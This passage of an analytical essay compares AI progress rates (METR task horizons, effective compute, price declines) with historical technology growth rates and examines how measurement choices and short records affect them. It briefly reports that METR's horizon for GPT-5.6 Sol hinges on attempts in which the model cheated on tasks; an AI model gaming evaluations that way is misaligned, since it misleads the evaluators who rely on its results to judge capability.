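| 2019–2025, Kwa and colleagues | 207 days | 1.22 | 1.05–1.53 | 3.4 |
| Since 2019, larger suite | 196.5 days | 1.29 | Not given | 3.6 |
| Since 2023, original suite | 165 days | 1.53 | 1.20–1.96 | 4.6 |
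| Since 2023, larger suite | 131 days | 1.94 | 1.57–2.37 | 6.9 |
| Since 2024, original suite | 109 days | 2.33 | Not given | 10 |
| Since 2024, larger suite | 89 days | 2.86 | Not given | 17 |
| Later reading, 2026 | About 4 months | 2.1 | Not given | 8 |

METR (2026) released the larger suite, which has 228 tasks, in January. It kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. The four-month figure comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage in MIT Technology Review.

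The choice of tasks affects k even when the models stay almost the same. On the larger suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. These changes made the trend line since 2023 steeper. k rose by 0.40, which is more than the whole rate of Moore's law, although the trends for the two suites cover slightly different sets of models.

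The trend also depends on the starting year, and the trends since 2024 are based on few models and a short period. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that recent growth is about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024 (k = 2.30 and 1.10). It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) makes up a sizable share of spending on computing. Kwa and colleagues say that training models to act as agents may have given a one-time boost, but they think it is more likely to speed up the long-run trend.

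METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The rates in the table come from tasks that a computer can grade, so they may not apply to work that requires judgment.

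### Uncertain horizons and a steadier trend

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor has no effect on k, just like a change of units. Many errors in this measure are of that type. For example, if a suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, the measured horizons of all models will be too long.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

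Horizons differ even more between kinds of work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. Still, METR found similar exponential trends in other domains. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", which includes features such as unclear feedback or mistakes that an agent cannot undo. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on these and the less messy ones.

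Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope. METR's larger suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only 5 of them. If its estimates for the other 26 are too high, recent models appear to have improved faster than they did. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a practice that could also change the doubling time.

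### Measuring the newest models

The suite's tasks are now too short to measure the best models. None is longer than 30 hours, and METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty term had made the curves too shallow, and removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. If k is calculated from the first and last points of a two-year record, lowering the last point by 20 percent lowers k by 0.11.

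Other choices in the analysis matter more. METR tested several on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time:

| Analysis | 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard fit, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

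The second row is odd because a better record produces a shorter horizon. This happens because the curve has only two parameters, so a few failures on very easy tasks make it shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task. The adjustment for errors in task lengths is very uncertain. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempt times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

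GPT-5.6 Sol's result depends mostly on how METR treats attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026) published three values in June. The last column below shows growth over about ten and a half months from GPT-5, which had a horizon of 214 minutes.

| Cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | k since GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 h | 5–40 h | 1.3 |
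| Left out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h | 3.4 |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 h | Not given | 4.9 or more |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The lowest k matches the long-run trend and the highest is far above every trend in the earlier table, so this model cannot show whether growth has sped up or slowed down.

### The 80 percent horizon

Half of all attempts fail at the 50 percent horizon, which is too many for most practical uses. The same curve also gives the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time:

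80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is the same for all models, the 80 percent horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50 percent horizon and grows at the same k. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days (k = 1.24).

The gap between the two horizons may have widened since then. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. If the ratio between the horizons had really doubled in a year, k for that year would have been 0.69 lower at 80 percent than at 50 percent. But part of the gap comes from the shape of the curve used to estimate the horizons. Other reasonable curves raise the 80 percent horizon of recent models by up to 100 percent and lower the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent.

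The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), states that agents can reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. That is a k of roughly 1.1 or more. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in OpenAI's internal data on research tasks, the length of task agents complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. The comparison covers only five months, but it uses real work rather than tasks designed as tests.

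### Human time as a scale of difficulty

The task horizon leaves out price, but so do 21 of the 30 MIT measures. The unit is a bigger problem. A test shows which tasks an agent can do, and how often. It does not show how much more difficult one task is than another. Kwa and colleagues settle this by definition, by setting the difficulty of a task equal to the logarithm of human time. Suppose someone instead measures difficulty as human time raised to a power c. Because

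β(ln h − ln t) = (β/c)(ln h^c − ln t^c)

a curve with the slope β/c predicts the same success rate for every task and fits the results equally well. But the horizon on the new scale grows at c × k. No success rate, however precise, can determine which value of c is right.

For example, suppose this year's agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, and next year's does so on four-hour tasks. Suppose also that the longer tasks need twice as many lines of code, and that the specialists who can do them charge eight times as much per task.

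| Scale of difficulty | This year | Next year | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | 1 hour | 4 hours | 1.39 |
| Lines of code in the solution | 200 | 400 | 0.69 |
| Specialist's fee | $50 | $400 | 2.08 |

The agents, the tasks and the successes are the same in every row, but k varies by a factor of three.

Measured doubling times depend partly on how humans are timed. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. The doubling time was about 70 days (k = 3.6), compared with 143 days (k = 1.8) on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The annotators' estimates for the easiest tasks averaged about 4 minutes, but METR's contractors took about 33 minutes on a sample of them. For tasks of one to four hours, the estimates and the contractors' times agreed closely. The low estimates for easy tasks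 make weak models look weaker and progress look faster. The two sets of tasks also differ, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

A time horizon can also compare an AI agent's reliability with that of humans. People fail more often on long tasks, so an agent that fails half the time on them may still do as well as a person. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a blog post, defines the horizon by human-level reliability instead of a fixed 50 percent success rate, and finds that this horizon has risen much more steeply than METR's.

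The difficulty of a task for AI does not rise steadily with the time it takes a person. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's larger suite of tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Almost half of that increase, on a logarithmic scale, was in the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

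Unlike watts per kilogram, the measure can also become infinite while ability remains finite. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, at the required success rate, would have no longest task. Its horizon would be infinite, and so would k shortly before that point.

If the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months, it more than triples each year. O'Neill and colleagues overlook that this measures task length when they describe AI as becoming "over three times more capable each year". METR warns in its note on limitations that doubling this length does not double the degree of automation, partly because the remaining failures tend to be more complex and take people longer to fix.

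### An index without a zero

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, and the best score rises by about 15 points a year, according to Epoch AI. This index has no meaningful k because its zero is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale. A rise from 150 to 165 points would give a k of 0.095, the same as for solar panels. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same rise would be from 50 to 65 and k would be 0.26, although the order of the models and the gaps between them would be unchanged.

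Converting the index into an exponential does not give a meaningful growth rate, because the rate depends on an arbitrary divisor. If performance is defined as e^(score/10), a gain of 15 points a year gives a k of 1.5, but if it is defined as e^(score/30), the same gain gives a k of 0.5. The task horizon is also an exponential of a score, since METR's model estimates ability as ln h, but its scale comes from human time, which exists independently of the test.

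Such an index can still show whether progress has sped up, because the ratio of two slopes doesn't depend on where the index puts zero or how large a point is. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). That finding compares AI only with its own past, so it doesn't show how AI's rate of improvement ranks against that of batteries or engines.

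### The case for counting task length

Task length is a better basis for a growth rate than an index score. It has a real zero, so two hours is twice as long as one hour in any unit. It also has economic meaning, since employers pay for work by the hour. METR describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace with a 50 percent success rate. On this view, human time is no more arbitrary a scale than dollars, and it is a better scale than the lines of code in the example above because extra lines have no value in themselves.

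The economic meaning of task length has limits. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a client paid for a task and how often a model succeeded at it. Task length also depends on who does the task. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

Some of the MIT measures are arbitrary too. The measure for 3D printing counts its five parts equally, but nothing about the technology requires this, and squaring layer thickness, for example, would change k. The rate for superconductors is based on their critical temperature, and it can be calculated only because physicists use a scale that starts at absolute zero. In degrees Celsius, the values in that record would be negative and have no logarithm.

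The comparison only partly removes the objection. Each part of the 3D printing measure is a physical quantity that anyone can check with an instrument and a buyer can use directly. The horizon uses human time as a proxy for difficulty, which nobody can measure separately. Excluding the horizon on this ground alone would be strict, but its k is less comparable with the historical rates than a k for energy per kilogram.

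### Rank with and without the objection

If task length counts as performance, the horizon's growth rate ranks first in both collections of measured rates. Even the low end of its 2019–2025 interval, 1.05, is above DNA sequencing at 0.84, so it meets the test for an outlier. The trends since 2023 are higher still. Among the unconfirmed patent-based predictions, a k of 1.22 would rank below the 20 fastest domains. The highest horizon trend, 2.86, would rank first, but it is within the uncertainty of the top prediction.

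If the objection holds in full, neither the horizon nor the Epoch Capabilities Index can be ranked. Under a milder version, the horizon can still be ranked but may need a different scale. The 2019–2025 trend would lose first place among the MIT domains if c were below 0.53, which roughly means that difficulty grows with the square root of human time. It would leave the highest tenth if c were below 0.39. For the trend since 2023, the corresponding values are 0.34 and 0.25. The horizon therefore stays in the upper tail over a wide range of scales, but its position as an outlier depends more on accepting human time as the unit.

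## Effective compute as a combined rate

Task horizons have grown because developers have trained larger models and found better algorithms. Effective compute combines both kinds of progress by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a developer uses 10 times as much training compute as at the reference date, and each operation now achieves as much as three did then, effective compute is 30 times as high.

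Because the two quantities multiply, their values of k add up:

k of effective compute = k of training compute + k of algorithmic efficiency

If training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 15. The corresponding k is 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71, higher than the top patent-based prediction of 2.288. But about 44 percent of this k comes from higher spending, so it is not an improvement rate.

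### The first estimate

The idea goes back at least to 2020, when Hernandez and Brown asked how much computation it would have taken to reach the AI capabilities of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012. Scaling up meant using more computation, correspondingly larger networks and datasets, and some tuning, but no new ideas. They had first considered what an elite team could have done in 2012 with a huge computing budget, but nobody can observe that.

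The training compute of the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and image recognition had become 25 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Hernandez and Brown also divided the growth in training compute between Moore's law and spending. With a doubling every two years over six years, the split is as follows:

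| Source of growth, 2012–2018 | Factor | k |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 8 | 0.35 |
| Spending and use of more chips in parallel | 37,500 | 1.76 |
| Algorithms | 25 | 0.54 |
| Effective compute | 7.5 million | 2.64 |

Spending and parallel use account for two thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Without them, the gain is 200-fold, or k = 0.88, just above the 0.84 for DNA sequencing.

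Hernandez and Brown call this estimate speculative and think 25 is probably too low, because new capabilities could represent a further 100-fold gain or more. A factor of 100 over six years would add 0.77 to k.

### Effective compute per dollar

A version that leaves out spending appears in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy. Let H be the number of FLOP a year that a dollar's worth of hardware can perform, and S the number of effective FLOP that each actual FLOP is worth. The cost of one effective FLOP a year is then 1 / (H × S), so

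k of effective compute per dollar = k of computing per dollar + k of algorithmic efficiency

By GATE's figures, an H100 costs about $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar of its price. If computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, a dollar spent a year later buys 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which achieve as much as 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did a year earlier. Effective compute per dollar therefore grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, or k = 1.50, and doubling the budget does not change this rate.

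This rate applies to someone who buys new hardware. A company that keeps its existing chips benefits only from better algorithms, so it gains a factor of 3 a year.

Genewein and colleagues multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get an 11.25-fold annual increase in effective compute, which they round down to 10. When they leave out investment, they estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least 4 a year. Only the factor of 4 is comparable with the rates in the historical datasets.

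### Low and high estimates

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for algorithmic progress. Some estimates are lower. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the gain at around 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. The table below combines each of five estimates with the same growth in hardware and training compute.

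| Algorithmic efficiency per year | With computing per dollar (1.5 times) | k | With training compute (5 times) | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 0.88 | 8 times | 2.08 |
| 2.1 times | 3.2 times | 1.15 | 10.5 times | 2.35 |
| 3 times | 4.5 times | 1.50 | 15 times | 2.71 |
| 6 times | 9 times | 2.20 | 30 times | 3.40 |
| 60 times | 90 times | 4.50 | 300 times | 5.70 |

Varying the hardware estimate too widens the per-dollar range only slightly. Hardware growth of 1.3 times a year combined with the lowest algorithmic estimate gives a factor of 2.1 a year (k = 0.73), while growth of 1.66 times combined with the highest algorithmic estimate gives a factor of 100 (k = 4.60). The lower combination would rank first among the MIT domains but second among the cost series, behind DNA sequencing.

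Combining two extremes exaggerates the uncertainty, because both estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by the full amount. If the errors are independent, the distances from the central values of k combine as

distance for the total = √(distance for hardware² + distance for algorithms²)

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, provides an interval for the algorithmic part. He needed one for a model of whether AI could keep speeding up its own research without more hardware or researchers. He averaged four estimates, giving half the weight to the first:

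| Source | k |
|---|---|
| Price of open-weight models on science questions, after subtracting cheaper hardware | 1.17 |
| Training compute for language models | 0.99 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 0.92 |
| Language-model improvements that do not depend on scale | 0.09 |

The average k for algorithms is 0.92, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 2.02. For hardware, Epoch AI estimates 0.40, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.28 to 0.52. Adding the two gives a k of 1.32 for effective compute per dollar. Its interval extends √(0.12² + 0.50²), or 0.51, below that estimate and √(0.12² + 1.10²), or 1.11, above it. The resulting range is 0.81 to 2.43, which is growth of 2.2 to 11 times a year. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from algorithms.

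Even this interval is probably too narrow. Tadepalli sets its width by averaging the four sources' uncertainties. This ignores how much the sources disagree, and one of their estimates is far below the interval. Using each source's own distribution, with the same weights, would put about one draw in six near 0.09. The low end for the total would fall to about 0.4, roughly the rate for AI chips alone.

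### When efficiency depends on scale

Adding the two values of k assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at any scale. *GATE* makes this assumption but lists it as a limitation. Ho and colleagues could not test it, because the older models in their data did not cover a wide enough range of training compute.

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the assumption is wrong for the largest gains. If so, the full measure can still describe how effective compute has grown, because developers did train at larger scales. But subtracting spending no longer works, because some of the efficiency gain would not have happened without that spending.

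Suppose part of the efficiency gain is proportional to training compute raised to a power d. If training compute grows at a rate g, this part grows at d × g. On a fixed budget, training compute grows only as fast as computing per dollar, at a rate h, so this part grows at d × h. The simple sum is therefore too high by

d × (g − h)

which is d times the growth rate of spending.

A d of 0.35 fits Gundlach and colleagues' result that modern transformers, trained at ever larger scales, gain about 63 percent a year against an older design. With g = 1.41 and h = 0.41, the correction is also 0.35. It lowers the per-dollar rate from 1.50 to 1.15, or from 4.5 to 3.2 times a year.

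The rate is even lower for developers who train only small models. Gundlach and colleagues' results for small training runs imply an algorithmic k of about 0.30, which gives a per-dollar total of 0.71, or about a doubling each year. The researchers conclude that companies with large computing budgets have gained far more from new algorithms than smaller developers have.

The correction is uncertain because it relies on extrapolated results. Tadepalli gives Gundlach and colleagues' total efficiency gain for 2012–2023 as 6,930-fold, but their paper now gives 3,360-fold. But using the newer figure lowers the average k only from 0.80 to 0.74. The gain that doesn't depend on scale is about 2.6-fold in both versions.

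### Lower precision and faster software

Adding the rates can also count the same saving twice or miss it. Shorter number formats, for example, raise computing per dollar if the hardware measure counts operations, and an efficiency rate inferred from prices may already include that gain.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers halve the number of bits every two years, which adds 0.35 to k. Suppose also that chips improve at 0.40 with number format held constant and that other algorithmic gains contribute 0.75.

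| Where the saving from shorter numbers counts | Sum | k | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.75 | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| In both hardware and algorithms | 0.75 + 1.10 | 1.85 | 6.4 |
| In neither | 0.40 + 0.75 | 1.15 | 3.2 |

The bottom row is a real possibility. Hernandez and Brown count operations without regard to their precision and note that they miss the gain from using shorter numbers. Epoch AI's hardware rate corrects for the number of bits, so it misses this gain too. Adding the two rates would understate how fast the cost of training falls when shorter numbers work equally well. The central estimate of 1.50 omits the same gain, because its algorithmic part also comes from counts of training FLOP.

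Software that runs the same operations faster is another possible overlap. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that better algorithms double effective compute every nine months, and suggests that this includes gains from better GPU code libraries. These libraries raise the speed a chip achieves, so combining that estimate with a hardware rate based on achieved speed could count their gains twice. A hardware rate based on peak speeds from datasheets avoids this overlap. The overlap is probably small, because Gundlach finds that savings in FLOP track savings in training time well and that other software gains look relatively minor.

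### From one benchmark to others

An efficiency gain measured on one task may not apply to another. The gains in image recognition came mostly from general techniques, such as sparser networks and better ways to scale them, but Hernandez and Brown caution that the same techniques might bring only small gains on some reasoning tasks. They measured only tasks that had attracted heavy investment and seen large progress.

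Efficiency improved at similar rates for training and running image models. The computation needed to classify an image at AlexNet's level fell 18-fold in five years (k = 0.58), and at the level of a stronger network it fell 10-fold in three and a half years (k = 0.66). The rate for training was 0.52, so for image recognition it makes little difference whether effective compute refers to training a model or running it.

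Differences between tasks are larger. With hardware growth of 1.5 times a year, the total k is 0.93 using the image recognition rate and 1.78 using the 61-fold gain in translation over three years.

A model that has to match an older one on several tests needs enough computation for the most demanding test. If better algorithms reduce the computation required at a rate of 1.10 on one test and 0.52 on another, the slower rate eventually determines the total. Adding the hardware rate of about 0.41 then gives 0.93 instead of 1.50. On a test where algorithms brought no gain, the total would be the hardware rate alone.

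### A check against prices

If sellers passed on all savings from chips and algorithms, and nothing else affected prices, the price of a fixed capability would fall at the same rate as effective compute per dollar rises. The table compares the central estimate of 1.50 with the price declines that several studies found.

| Price measure | k of price decline | Difference from 1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu's index for the whole market | 0.51 | −0.99 |
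| Open-weight models, science questions | 1.53 | 0.03 |
| *The Price of Progress*, overall range | 1.61–2.30 | 0.11–0.80 |
| Roodman and Bye, per task | 2.56 | 1.06 |
| Epoch AI, per token, median | 3.91 | 2.41 |

The close match for open-weight models is encouraging because competition keeps their margins low. The efficiency rate used here, 3 times a year, comes from training data, so it is independent of the price decline. *The Price of Progress* derived its own efficiency rate by subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware from this same price decline, so adding the hardware back to that rate would only return the original figure. The match could still easily be a coincidence, because the algorithmic part of the price decline has a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75 times a year.

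Genewein and colleagues attribute faster price declines to price competition and better methods of serving models to users. Tadepalli adds that developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. One way is to overtrain a small model, using more data than would be best if training were the only cost. Another is distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold.

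At that exchange rate, using a fivefold increase in training compute entirely for this purpose would cut running costs by a factor of 2.2 to 5, which adds 0.80 to 1.61 to k. This could explain the whole gap to Roodman and Bye's estimate. Higher spending may therefore also account for part of the fall in the price users pay, even though that price is an intensive measure. The effect has a limit. *GATE* cites evidence that most individual techniques can shift only one or two orders of magnitude of computation between training and running a model.

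Zhu's index differs in the other direction. Its low figure is compatible with fast improvement in chips and algorithms, because the index covers the whole market and sellers do not have to pass on their savings.

### Combined measures in the historical data

Some of the historical rates also come from multiplying several kinds of performance. Triulzi and Magee list these units for four of the six fastest MIT domains:

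| Domain | Measure | k | Includes cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | Kilobits per second × kilometers, per million dollars | 0.651 | Yes |
| MRI | 1 / (millimeters × seconds × dollars) | 0.475 | Yes |
| 3D printing | Speed × build volume / (layer thickness × machine size × cost) | 0.376 | Yes |
| CT | 1 / (millimeters × scan time) | 0.367 | No |

In optical telecommunication, k is the sum of the growth rates of capacity and distance, minus the growth rate of cost. For MRI, finer detail, shorter scans and lower costs each add to k. The dataset has only one combined value per observation, so it does not show how much each part contributed.

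Spending more on the same equipment doesn't raise any of these measures. For example, two identical optical links carry twice as much data as one but also cost twice as much, so capacity times distance per dollar stays the same. The equivalent AI measure is effective compute per dollar, at 1.50. The 15-fold yearly growth in total effective compute has no counterpart among these domains.

Multiplying more components into a measure usually raises its k, because each component that improves adds its own rate. This may help explain why combined measures are common near the top of the MIT list, but combining components does not guarantee a high rank. Milling machines, measured by horsepower over accuracy, have a k of only 0.034.

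Effective compute per dollar is also less direct than the MIT measures. For an MRI scanner, someone can record the resolution, scan time and price together. Effective compute usually combines trends from different samples and years and relies on an estimate of how much computation older methods would have needed. A direct alternative is to track the dollar cost of training a model to a fixed score, as the public contest for image networks did, but the contest's record covers less than a year.

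Mixed-integer programming solvers, an older technology, are a closer comparison for AI than a single device is, because they also combine software with hardware. Multiplying their 21-year gains from algorithms and from Moore's law gives roughly a billion-fold improvement, or k = 0.99. AI's central rate of 1.50 is about one and a half times as high. If Nordhaus's figure of 0.61 for computing per dollar in 1995–2006 replaced the Moore's law rate, the solver rate would be about 1.25, and AI's lead would shrink to 20 percent.

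Effective compute per dollar can therefore be ranked as a measure of how cheaply developers obtain computation and put it to use. It does not show how fast AI's abilities improve. Douglas and Verstyuk model AI research output as

output = A × computing^0.20 × researchers^0.80

where A stands for other influences on productivity. They derive the 0.20 from the share of income that research organizations do not pay to staff. If algorithmic efficiency acts like additional computing in this formula, a k of 1.50 contributes only 0.30 to the growth of output. Their exponent comes from economic theory and may not apply to a single AI model. Still, it shows how effective compute could grow faster than any measured technology while the resulting performance improves at an ordinary rate.

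## How short records and selection affect the ranking

Most of AI's rates come from records of two to seven years, and a technology's rate can differ greatly between windows of that length. Genome sequencing is the clearest example in the historical data. Triulzi and Magee give it a k of 0.293, based on seven points between 1970 and 2004, while Farmer and Lafond give 0.84, from 13 yearly points starting in 2001.

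The two genome sequencing rates cover different periods. Their units also differ, but that does not explain the gap. One series tracks base pairs per dollar and the other tracks the cost of a human-size genome, which has a fixed number of base pairs, so each is roughly the inverse of the other. The later rate would move genome sequencing from 11th to first among the 30 MIT domains, and the earlier rate would move it from first to fifth among the 66 cost series. If k was 0.293 until 2001 and 0.84 for the next 12 years, its average over all 43 years is 0.45, the same as for DRAM.

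A single year of data can also change k. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reuses most of the cost series but leaves out years without production figures. This shortens the laser diode series from 13 years to 12 and lowers its k from 0.36 to 0.29. If the missing year was at one end of the series, the cost of laser diodes fell by about two thirds in that year.

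### Lasting and temporary shocks

How far a short record can stray from the long-run rate depends on what happens after an unusual year. A straight-line fit assumes that

ln(cost in year t) = starting value − k × t + error in year t

Each error affects only its own year. If a cheap raw material puts a product's cost 20 percent below the trend line this year, the forecast for next year is still on the line.

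In a random walk with drift, the model that Farmer and Lafond use, each year starts from where the last one ended:

ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) − k + shock

Here the 20 percent saving is permanent, and later costs fall from the new, lower level. Shocks therefore accumulate, so a series can move far from its original line even if k never changes.

The error of a measured rate follows in two steps. Over m years, the logarithm of cost falls by m × k, minus the sum of m shocks. Dividing by m gives k minus the average shock. If the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K, their average has a standard deviation of K/√m, so

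standard error of k = K / √m

The error of k under the random walk depends on the number of years in the record, not the number of observations. If METR tested a hundred models released within two years, it would know the level of each year more precisely but would still have only two years of shocks. Extra observations do reduce the error under the straight-line model, though a longer record reduces it much more. With one observation a year, doubling the length of the record divides the error by 2.8 under the straight-line model but by only 1.4 under the random walk.

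Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk because it forecasts better on average, especially a few years ahead. Most of their series are too short for a formal test of whether shocks last. Lafond and colleagues add evidence from regressions of cost on cumulative production. When they used levels instead of yearly changes, about half of the technologies showed a warning sign of spurious regression, in which two drifting series seem related only because both drift.

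The shocks are not fully independent either. Farmer and Lafond could estimate the link between one year's shock and the next for 45 improving technologies, and it was positive for 35 of them, so good years tend to follow good years. Part of this may come from using yearly averages, since averaging can create such a pattern by itself. If the link has the strength that best matches their forecast errors, the standard error of a seven-year rate is about a third larger than K/√m.

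### Faster technologies are noisier

K is larger for technologies that improve quickly. Across the 53 cost series with significant improvement, Farmer and Lafond fit the line

K = 0.02 + 0.76k

with a standard error of 0.04 on the slope and an R² of 0.87. They had no prior reason to expect this. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

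| Series | k | Measured K | K from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| DRAM | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The upper part of the line is based on very few series. Transistors and hard disks are both well below it and DNA sequencing is above it, so the slope depends heavily on DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond also fit a curve, K = 0.51 × k^0.72, which rises more slowly at high rates and has a lower R² (0.73). The line and the curve give similar values for most historical technologies but very different ones for AI.

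For a fast technology, the line makes K about three quarters of the rate k. The 95 percent interval after m years is then about plus or minus 1.5/√m of the rate, or 56 percent after seven years. Narrowing it to plus or minus 20 percent would take about 55 years.

### Applying the noise to AI's rates

The table below shows both fits applied to six AI rates. The 95 percent intervals include only lasting yearly noise, not error in measuring AI's performance or price.

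| AI measure | k | Years | Interval, line | Interval, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, performance per dollar | 0.40 | 3 | 0.03–0.77 | 0.10–0.70 |
| Image recognition efficiency | 0.52 | 7 | 0.21–0.83 | 0.29–0.75 |
| Language-model efficiency (2024 estimate) | 1.10 | 11 | 0.59–1.61 | 0.78–1.42 |
| Task horizon since 2019 | 1.29 | 7 | 0.55–2.03 | 0.84–1.74 |
| Price per task, competition mathematics | 2.46 | 1.6 | −0.47–5.39 | 0.96–3.96 |
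| Task horizon since 2024 | 2.86 | 2 | −0.18–5.90 | 1.36–4.36 |

For the task horizon since 2019, the line gives a K of 1.0. Dividing K by the square root of 7 gives a standard error of 0.38 and an interval of about 0.5 to 2.0. For the horizon since 2024, K is 2.2 and the interval includes no progress. On that reading, two years of data provide almost no information about the long-run rate.

The estimates in the last four rows are extrapolations beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest series in the fit, and nobody knows whether AI follows the same pattern. The rate for AI chips is well within the range of the fit. The interval for chips, 0.03 to 0.77, is much wider than Epoch AI's 90 percent interval of 0.31 to 0.51, which describes the 2023–2025 trend rather than the rate to expect over a longer period. Language-model efficiency has the longest record of the six, and disagreements over how to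 measure efficiency matter more than the record's length.

### The noise in the AI series themselves

AI's own records are too short to give a firm value of K, but the task horizon provides a rough one. A random walk stays fairly close to the best straight line through it. Over m years, its typical distance from that line is K√(m/15), so the share of the variation that the line leaves unexplained can be turned into an estimate of K. For evenly spaced models,

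K = k × √[m(1 − R²) / (0.8R²)]

Kwa and colleagues found a k of 1.22 and an R² of at least 0.96 for models released over about six years. These figures give a K of at most about 0.7, which is between 0.95 for the line and 0.58 for the curve. With a K of 0.7, the seven-year rate of 1.29 has an interval of 0.77 to 1.81.

The true K may be lower, since part of the distance from the line must come from errors in measuring each AI model's horizon, and those errors do not carry over to the next model. If all of the distance came from measurement errors, the straight-line model would be right and the interval would be closer to the 1.05 to 1.53 that Kwa and colleagues published.

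The same formula shows why a close fit is weak evidence of a precise rate. A random walk with a k of 1.29 and a K of 1.0 would typically have an R² of about 0.94 over seven years, even though the uncertainty in its k is ±0.74.

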